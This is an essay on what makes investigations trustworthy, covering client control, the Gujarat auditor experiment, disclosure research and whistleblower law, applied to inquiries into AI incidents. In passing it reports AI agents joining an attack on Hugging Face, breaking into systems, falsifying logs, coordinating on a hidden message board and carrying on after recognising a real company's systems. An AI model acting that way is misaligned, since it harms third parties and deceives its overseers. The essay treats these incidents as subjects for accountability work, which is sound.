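| Control of evidence | The university, which later withheld files from the state | Baylor, which promised full access | OpenAI | The committee and others; investigators could report refusals |
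| Payment and other ties | University paid; firm also defended it in court | Baylor paid; firm also gave legal advice | OpenAI paid | Committee paid; firm barred from its other work for years |
| Publication | No report; one letter to the state | Regents' 13-page summary | A few paragraphs | Complete report, agreed in advance |
| Power to compel a remedy | None | None; regents replaced leaders | None; board kept Altman | None; committee fired Ashley |

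### Why the client's money mattered less

All four clients paid for their investigations, and experiments with factory auditors show that payment can distort findings. The Olympic report is more trustworthy mainly because the committee gave up control over publication before it knew what the investigators would find. OpenAI's directors and Baylor's regents decided what to release after hearing the findings, so their summaries might have read much the same if the findings had been worse.

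It also helped that the committee, having first asked who had known about Nassar and when, agreed to include the wider conditions that had let him continue. McPhee and Dowden could therefore criticise the committee's long-standing policy of leaving child protection to the separate sports federations. A timeline of who knew about Nassar would not have revealed that policy. Verdict's *The Latest Report on Institution-based Sex Abuse* (2018) notes that the investigators' mandate excluded recommendations. The exclusion made McPhee and Dowden's report less useful to reformers, but gives little reason to doubt its facts.

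Baylor also published findings against its own interest, so willingness to accept criticism cannot fully explain the difference. But much of the criticism Baylor published was general and came from the regents. McPhee and Dowden named people, gave dates and cited documents in 233 pages, so anyone who thought they were wrong could dispute a particular claim.

Some of the criticism probably did the committee little harm. Blackmun had resigned in the month the investigation began, and new leaders may welcome a report that blames their predecessors. Nearly 200 women had already spoken about Nassar's abuse in court, so there was less left to conceal. But Ashley was still in his job, and the committee fired him on the day the report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). A detailed public record of 14 months of inaction was also likely to help anyone suing the committee.

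Even with these terms, Nassar's survivors declined to speak to McPhee and Dowden because they doubted the investigators' independence from the committee, which had hired them. The survivors were among the most important witnesses, and the investigators had to use their public statements and court testimony in place of interviews.

Ropes & Gray could not force anyone to cooperate either. The FBI and three sports federations refused to provide documents. The former head of USA Gymnastics answered most questions but cited privilege in refusing to discuss the removal of records from the national team's training centre. Forsyth had far more power than the firm to obtain evidence, because he could get a search warrant, but he had less freedom to publish it. He was also prosecuting three people, and professional rules prevented him from publishing facts that might influence a jury. The State News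 (2018) reported that his contract also required the attorney general's office to approve any report before its release.

### The case for keeping privilege

The Supreme Court said in Upjohn that the purpose of privilege is to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and clients. Without it, an organisation that suspects something is wrong has a reason not to look, because its findings may go to the people suing it. Employees would have a similar reason to say little. An AI developer might hesitate to search hundreds of millions of transcripts if every analysis its lawyers requested would become evidence against it.

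Baylor's experience lends some support to this argument. The regents commissioned a thorough review, admitted the main failures and removed senior people. They then spent years in court over the files and lost most of the protection they had expected. Another university's lawyers could reasonably conclude that Baylor should have said less.

This is a good argument for letting organisations take legal advice in confidence, but it does not justify presenting that advice to the public as an independent investigation. Michigan State wanted the reassurance of an inquiry and the secrecy of a legal defence. The Olympic Committee separated the two by having McPhee and Dowden collect facts for publication, while it remained free to consult other lawyers in private.

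Giving up privilege did not stop people from talking to the investigators. They interviewed more than 100 people, including over 60 current and former staff of the committee and USA Gymnastics, and the two organisations made available every current employee they asked to see. But this was one inquiry into a scandal that was already public, so it cannot show that witnesses would be as open at the start of an inquiry into one that was not. Some employees surely say less to an investigator who will publish. A developer could reduce this problem by having its own lawyers hold confidential interviews, while a separate investigator with no duty to defend the company examined the transcripts and reported on them in full.

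## Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

Nobody can say what a different investigator would have found at Baylor or OpenAI, so cases like theirs cannot show how much it matters that the client chose and paid the firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured this effect for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual, while others had to accept an auditor drawn at random.

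### The old system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the economists beforehand that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. The low price of audits is a likely reason they were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost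 about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

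Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting them. The economists could therefore compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions in both groups.

The legal limit for airborne dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat measurements. Clustering alone would not have proved that auditors were making numbers up, because factories might have cleaned up only as much as the law required, but the repeat measurements ruled out that explanation.

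Under the old system, 55.7% of the repeat measurements across all pollutants were within the limit, but auditors reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often. The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still put 39% of their dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

These figures show how little the old audits were worth to the regulator. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, the chance that a reading reported as compliant was really over the limit was

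28.8 / (55.7 + 28.8) ≈ 34%

A regulator who ignored the audits altogether and assumed the average would have put it at 44%. Under the new system, about 61.5% of readings were truly within the limit and auditors falsely added another 5.4 points, which gives

5.4 / (61.5 + 5.4) ≈ 8%

Some audit firms reported truthfully on plants under the new system while skewing their reports on plants under the old one. Nine firms in the first year, and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The difference therefore did not arise just because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

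Average pollution from factories in the new group also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but usually did so, or threatened to, when readings passed ten times the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

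### A package that is hard to take apart

Every plant in the new group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show which ones produced the results. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor on a generous flat fee could take the money and keep inventing readings if nobody checked. Checks alone would be weak if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

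Reported pollution in the new group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay may have contributed, but other things could have changed between the years. Auditors who had recently undergone a repeat check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they now thought their work there might be checked too.

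The study lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked if it had run longer. India has since adopted part of the idea. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that national rules now provide for random assignment of auditors, but treats the auditors' independence and the funding as open questions. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

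The experiment mainly changed who pays and can dismiss the investigator, which is one of the six questions that decide whether outsiders can trust an investigation. Gujarat had already settled most of the others reasonably. The law required an audit every year, a fixed list of pollutants set its scope, auditors took their own samples, and the report went to the regulator, which could shut the plant. Despite these protections, the audits were close to worthless. A commissioned investigation at an AI developer usually lacks even these protections.

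### Bias without bribes

Unlike an auditor who reports a measurement he never took, an investigator who reads an ambiguous transcript too kindly may not know he is doing so. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction".

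*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap is modest, but the setting strongly discouraged bias. There was no real client, the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and the participants had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

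The second experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value, with a cash reward for coming close to a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for more work from the client afterwards. Moore and colleagues had expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased, but found no significant difference. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their clients in private, gave estimates that favoured them.

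Knowing that a role can bias judgment didn't help much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the experimenters varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The bias reappeared, but closeness did not significantly affect it. Each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six groups, so a moderate effect of money or closeness could easily have been missed. The results are therefore weak evidence that these factors don't matter, but better evidence that bias can persist without a financial incentive.

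The agents had also begun as advocates who advised one side in public, and some may have repeated the same view in private just to be consistent. A developer's own staff, who explain a product to customers and then investigate it, are in much the same position. So was Michigan State's law firm, which defended the university while reviewing its conduct. METR and Redwood had never had to argue OpenAI's case, so the experiments apply less directly to them.

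Better incentives worked in Gujarat and cash rewards for accuracy failed in the laboratory because the two studies tested different faults. Gujarat's auditors could easily stop inventing numbers once they had a financial reason to, whereas Moore's agents were already trying to be accurate and didn't know how. Investigating why a model misbehaved involves some of the first problem and a great deal of the second.

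### Does it help to declare the conflict?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that readers can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure could leave readers worse off. In the experiment, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in a jar or advised the estimators. Advisers could examine the jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accuracy. In two of the three groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups saw a note, in large type, disclosing this.

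Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators who read the warning discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but this did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their typical error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

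Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect people to apply to their advice, or they may feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned.

The evidence that estimators were harmed is weaker than the rest of the result. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth, and the average estimate in the disclosed group was $18.14, almost exactly right. The group's larger errors came from individual guesses, which were more scattered. A second experiment used local house prices, which people judged more accurately. The houses had sold for roughly $175,000 to $200,000, but advisers' suggested prices averaged about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed.

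Later research is mixed. The same team followed up with *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). FORRT's public record of replications lists one direct replication of that paper, by Sunita Sah in 2019. Sah again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no sign that it harmed the people receiving the advice. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither harm nor benefit from disclosure, and the advisers in that study did not think deception more acceptable after a disclosure.

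The idea that a good deed gives people licence for a bad one has also fared poorly in other research. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes three failures to reproduce one well-known result, the last with 940 participants. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, note that several large replications found no effect or a much smaller one. If disclosure does make advice worse, deliberate exaggeration probably explains it better than moral licensing does.

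Some experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that most of these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, for instance by showing recipients afterwards that the advice lay outside the range the adviser knew to be possible. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one for AI, because when an investigator concludes that a model was honestly confused, nobody can later check that conclusion against a known answer.

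Readers also don't know how much to discount a report for a conflict of interest. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, most reviewers for scientific journals were confident that they could correct for a conflict once they knew of it, but even experienced reviewers usually could not explain how. METR's readers have the same difficulty with its admission about its drafting, though they are better off knowing, since there is little reason to think the admission made the report worse.

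Disclosure seems to help most when people can avoid the conflict of interest they would have to declare. In three experiments with real money, *Nothing to Declare* found that disclosure rules could help in that situation, though they had generally been ineffective when the conflict was unavoidable. An AI evaluator can refuse consulting fees and, with enough donations, pay for its own computing, but it still needs the developer's permission to see the developer's transcripts.

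### Access as a form of payment

A Gujarat factory influenced its auditor mainly through the prospect of next year's contract. A developer can influence an evaluator in the same way, without paying it, by deciding whether to invite it back. METR's refusal of payment from developers therefore removes the financial pressure, but not the pressure to keep its access or any reliance on free computing. Dependence on access is in one way worse than dependence on fees, because an evaluator can seek a donor to replace a lost fee, but only OpenAI can grant it access to OpenAI.

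A lenient auditor in Gujarat lost little because the regulator barely read the reports, but a developer that invites METR wants the public to believe the result, and a reputation for leniency would make METR useless for that. Duflo and colleagues think reputation does more to keep auditors honest in markets with only a few firms, but they add that recent American history, including Arthur Andersen and the credit-rating agencies, suggests it isn't enough without a regulator. Reputation also disciplines auditors slowly, and mostly for errors that somebody eventually discovers.

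Copying the Gujarat system would mean taking the choice of investigator away from the developer. An independent body could keep a list of qualified teams, pick one at random after each serious incident and pay it from a fund that all developers pay into. The developer would have to let that team in. Investigators who merely refused the developer's fees would achieve only part of this, and the experiment does not show that part of the system would work on its own.

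The list of auditors would be short at first, because few groups have the skills. A new team would also need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have a lot to learn about a client, as in financial accounting. The drawback is that auditors would become familiar with the developer's engineers, and a laboratory result about a few minutes of small talk is almost no evidence of how a year of working beside them would affect an auditor.

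### What a second measurement could check

The repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no such standard for the severity of model misbehaviour. Two teams could read the same transcripts and agree on everything the model did, but still disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic reversed its own judgement of the incidents it reported in July, although most of the facts had stayed the same.

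Outsiders also lack the warning sign that exposed Gujarat's auditors. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 audit readings over the two years and could see them clustering just under the limit. Four incidents at Anthropic are too few to show a suspicious pattern, and there is no limit for results to cluster under.

Still, much of what an investigator reports can be counted. A second team could take a random fifth of the transcripts and check how many agents joined an attack, how many falsified a log and how many considered telling a human. With access to the model, it could also repeat experiments such as Anthropic's re-runs of Mythos 5. Large differences between the two teams' results would show that something was wrong, though not which team was at fault.

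Paying AI investigators for accuracy would be riskier. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the repeat measurements because those were close to the truth. If AI investigators were paid more for agreeing with a second team, each team would earn the most by giving the verdict it expected from the other, which would often be the conventional one.

Planted cases would avoid this. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Secretly changing a river would be awkward, but changing a set of transcripts is fairly easy. An independent body could plant unfamiliar cases, as Anthropic could have done to test its own search, and pay investigators partly according to the share they found. This would test how well investigators search, but not whether they describe what they find too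 kindly, which is the error Moore's agents made while trying to be fair.

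## Internal reporting channels and employees who speak up

An outside investigator can spend weeks searching for something that an employee already knows. Some OpenAI staff, for example, had come across the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies set up internal reporting channels to get this kind of information to someone who can act on it.

A company with an internal reporting channel has to receive the concern, protect the person who raised it, pass it to someone who is not involved, keep a record and report the outcome. The channel can still fail if the company does most of this well. The 2014 complaint about Larry Nassar reached the correct office at Michigan State, but that office relied on his colleagues' opinions.

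### What happens to people who report

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 version, they credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, ahead of industry regulators (16%), the media (14%) and auditors (14%). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, revealed 6%. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody exposed and those that a company quietly stopped after an internal complaint, so it can't show how often employees speak up.

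Most of the employees who exposed fraud seem to have ended up worse off, according to the passage quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010). The exception was people who could bring a qui tam suit, in which someone with evidence of fraud against the government sues and keeps part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards helped expose fraud without producing more frivolous suits. A misleading report about an AI incident would seldom involve money owed to the government, so a developer's staff could rarely bring such a suit.

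*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries. Half first reported to someone inside their organisation, but more than 80% eventually told an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. These figures probably exaggerate how often internal reports fail, because the cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which would not include an engineer whose manager fixed the problem within a week.

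AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may therefore increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure can't establish this unless we also know what share of whistleblowers report internally. If 90% of them did, they would make up 90% of retaliation cases even if reporting externally were just as risky.

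### Counting reports

Some reporting channels fail before anyone reads the complaint. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes tested channels by reporting four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. About one-fifth of the companies had obstacles to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, according to ProMarket. An outside body could run the same test on AI developers. The test would be useful for checking whether reports arrive, but it would not show whether the company acts on them.

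Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Companies that used their internal reporting systems more actively had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In 2018, the same researchers estimated that each standard deviation of extra use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years.

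A company can receive more reports than another while having fewer problems, because the number of reports also depends on how willing employees are to make them. Suppose staff at one company see 100 problems and report 10% of them, while staff at another see 50 and report 60%. The first company receives 10 reports and the second 30. As Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* points out, a small number may mean that employees think reporting is futile. Many executive teams nevertheless told researchers that their goal was zero reports. An article published by NAVEX Global (2018) observes that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the system.

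The correlation between more reports and fewer lawsuits does not prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. Good management may cause both. In a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*, Stubben and Welch say that companies with weaker governance and internal controls use their reporting systems less. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and benefits from the conclusion, though that is no reason to think the numbers are wrong.

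Even if the effect is real, fewer lawsuits may not mean less harm. A company that hears of a problem early can fix it, but it can also settle privately with the victim or start preparing its defence. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study of channels where punishment is mild and hesitant, warns that a channel can make a company look compliant even when misconduct is common.

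Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken offered an explanation for little-used reporting channels in a 2000 article on organisational silence. They argued that silence is often collective, and not just a matter of individual timidity. Managers who fear bad news, or who assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best, tend to keep decisions to themselves and give employees few ways to send information upwards. Employees then come to share the belief that raising a problem is useless or dangerous. The article is theoretical and presents no measurements, but it gives a good reason to doubt that a hotline will change much if staff have already seen how their managers react to bad news.

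As far as the public record shows, no whistleblower exposed the attack on Hugging Face or the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July. Employees may have had nothing to add, or some may have had something to add and told their managers or nobody. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how the reporting channels at both companies work in practice.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them.

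OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline by then, which it later said it had opened in April 2024. A company that wants to keep problems private has reason both to invite staff to raise concerns internally and to make it expensive to repeat them outside. Outsiders should have put little weight on the silence of former employees before May 2024, since some of them had signed away their right to criticise the company.

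A second dispute concerned what staff could tell the government. Whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In August 2024, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to the company's chief executive about the complaint. He was concerned that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

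Dismissals are harder to judge than contracts. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part in the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues think such cases discourage other employees from speaking up either way, because almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation.

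### What developers promise and what staff believe

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Publishing such a policy was still unusual in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that they had unpublished policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish one. According to AIWI, that policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not yet published.

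OpenAI now divides concerns into two kinds, one of which is misconduct, meaning a breach of the law or company policy. Staff who report misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30. The company checks for conflicts of interest and, if the allegation is credible, assigns an investigator to gather documents and interview people.

When an "AI safety concern" is raised, such as unsafe model behaviour or a weak safeguard, the Compliance team consults experts and asks whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. It may refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

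The distinction has a sensible basis, since researchers disagree about safety every day and a company could not hold a formal inquiry each time. But as a result, a complaint about someone's expenses may get a more thorough investigation than a complaint that the company has misunderstood its own model.

Evidence on whether staff trust these channels is limited. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors for *AI Companies*, a campaign to make developers publish their policies. It reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's system, but gives no number or percentage. One insider who was poorly informed about the procedures said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels, though not dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when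 somebody took the whistleblowing training.

People with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so the interviews can show that distrust exists but not how common it is. AIWI began a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University in 2026 and was still collecting answers when it described the work. Developers could supply better evidence by publishing how many reports they received, what came of them, and how many of the people who made them had since left, but AIWI found no leading developer that published any of these. The number who left would be especially useful, because a developer can increase the number of reports just by advertising the hotline.

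### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report safety problems to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

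Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. These rules address several common ways that such channels fail, and they require more than OpenAI's policy promises for safety concerns in general.

However, the Act protects only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the test servers may be the first to notice a problem and still not be protected.

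The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley and other senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if that danger is not catastrophic. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation, and could win reinstatement and double back pay.

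The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. It would not clearly protect equity that an employee has yet to earn, which can be a large part of the pay at these companies. It would not stop an employer from withdrawing a foreign worker's visa sponsorship. It also would not protect anyone who went to the press, even after every official channel had failed. European Union law does protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example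 when the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. This objection has some force against disclosure to the press, but less against a report to an attorney general, who does not compete with the developers.

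### An engineer who disagrees with an incident report

Suppose an engineer in California reads her company's draft report on an incident. It says that the agents generally stopped once they recognised a real company's systems. She has read 40 of the transcripts, and in 12 of them the agents recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and carried on. The colleagues who wrote the draft know about these transcripts but consider them ambiguous. Her manager tells her the wording is final.

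She works at a company with a policy like OpenAI's and goes to Compliance. If she calls the matter a safety concern, Compliance may establish that the people who approved the report had seen the 12 transcripts, conclude that the right decision makers had enough information, and close the case without anyone recounting. The experts Compliance consults may well be the people who wrote the report, since few others know the incident. To get a formal investigation, she would have to allege misconduct, which means accusing colleagues of deliberately breaking the law or company policy when she may only think they are wrong.

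The policy promises that an employee will not be penalized for asking. However, AIWI warns that internal policies create legally enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim those rights.

Compliance could send her concern to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI's policy doesn't require it to. If the committee receives it, the directors can order a recount, but they can also mishandle the concern. Pari Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* describes an audit committee member who forwards a complaint to the general counsel without realising that the counsel has a conflict of interest. In her case, the general counsel might have approved the incident report. If her concern qualifies under SB 53, the directors should hear of it within about three months even if Compliance doesn't forward it, but the company may have published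 the report by then.

The engineer can write to the California attorney general without telling her employer. The company cannot stop the letter, though the attorney general's staff may lack the time or expertise to pursue it. If she maintains test servers, SB 53 probably does not protect her. If she works on safety incidents, her report must still concern something the Act covers. An attack that damaged one company would usually fall far short of the Act's threshold for catastrophe. She would have a better argument that the company broke the Act itself, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

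California's general whistleblower law would also protect her, whatever her job, if she had reasonable cause to believe that the report broke the law, even if she was wrong. But she would have to make a legal argument about a sentence in an incident report, probably with a lawyer's help, before she knew whether she could safely complain about it.

Under the federal bill, her job title would not matter, and she could go to a member of Congress, such as Casar, who has already asked Anthropic for its logs. But the bill protects a warning about a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", and her employer could present the Compliance review as its response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete those words.

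Finally, she might tell an outside evaluator who is already examining the incident. An evaluator with access to the transcripts could check her count within days, so it would be the most useful of the four recipients. However, the law gives her the least protection for this disclosure. SB 53 protects disclosures to public authorities and within the company, and the federal bill does much the same. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. She would therefore need her employer's permission. Anthropic gave its staff such permission for METR's investigation, but a company could withhold it or limit it to certain subjects.

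If the evaluator's own researcher found the 12 transcripts and wanted to report them against the developer's wishes, the federal bill would probably not protect the researcher either, because the researcher is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Anthropic's internal channel seems to be open to evaluators, but the reports go to Anthropic itself.

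## Two forms of outside oversight: reportable conduct schemes and a church safeguarding board

An employee who raises a concern inside a company has to trust the company to investigate it fairly. Some Australian states supervise the investigation when the concern is that a worker has harmed a child. Under their reportable conduct schemes, the institution still investigates, but it must notify a public body within days and report its findings, and the public body can intervene. The Church of England tried to get outside supervision without legal backing, through a board it created in 2021 and closed in 2023.

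### How the New South Wales scheme works

New South Wales started the first scheme in May 1999 under the state Ombudsman. In March 2020 it moved the scheme to a regulator, the Office of the Children's Guardian (2022), and made changes that the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse had recommended.

The duty to notify falls on the head of the institution. It begins when the head becomes aware of an allegation, even if the allegation has not been proved (Office of the Children's Guardian, *Identifying reportable allegations*, 2022). The scheme covers sexual offences and misconduct, assault, ill-treatment, neglect, and behaviour that causes a child significant emotional or psychological harm. It applies to employees, contractors and volunteers, whether or not there is a criminal case.

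The head has seven business days to notify the guardian. Before 2020 the limit was 30 days, and missing the new deadline may bring a penalty, according to IEU's *NSW reportable conduct scheme*, a teachers' union summary. The institution must then investigate as soon as possible, using its own staff or an outsider it hires, according to CRCA's *Reportable Conduct New South Wales* (2026), written for a group of Australian churches. If it can't finish within 30 days, it sends an interim report. The Office of the Children's Guardian's *Summary of fact sheet changes* (2025) confirms that these are business days, so the institution has about six weeks. When the investigation ends, the institution must make a finding on the allegation and report it.

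Under the Children's Guardian Act 2019, the guardian can also take complaints directly, exempt some kinds of conduct from reporting and order an institution to defer its investigation. It can investigate an allegation itself. According to Poynting Consulting, it can review an institution's systems for preventing and handling abuse even when no particular case has gone wrong.

The guardian received 2,836 notifications in 2024–25, up 18% from the year before and 69% over three financial years (Alston, 2026, *NSW child-safety watchdog faces rising reportable conduct workload*). That is about 11 every working day. No regulator could investigate so many cases thoroughly with its own staff, which is the practical argument for leaving most of the work to the institutions.

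### How well the schemes work

No published study seems to have tested these schemes as rigorously as Duflo and colleagues tested pollution auditors in Gujarat. As with reports to company hotlines, a rise in notifications could be a good or a bad sign.

Victoria, which began a similar scheme in 2017, provides some better evidence. The Commission for Children and Young People's *Commission's work drives increased accountability of organisations* (2025) reported 2,232 notifications in 2024–25. AAP's *Abuse claims surge against childcare, pre-school staff* adds that there were 968 reports to police, and that the state reassessed or was asked to reassess 484 people's clearance to work with children. Nobody can tell how many of these cases would have reached the authorities without the scheme, but a complaint that a church keeps to itself leads to none of these steps.

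The commission's acting head, Meena Singh, also said that some organisations "still show reluctance to substantiate complaints even when the evidence supports it", according to Ta Nea. So some institutions remain biased in their own favour even under supervision. But Singh could detect this because her staff could compare an institution's finding with the evidence behind it, which readers of Baylor's summary or OpenAI's few paragraphs about Sam Altman could not do.

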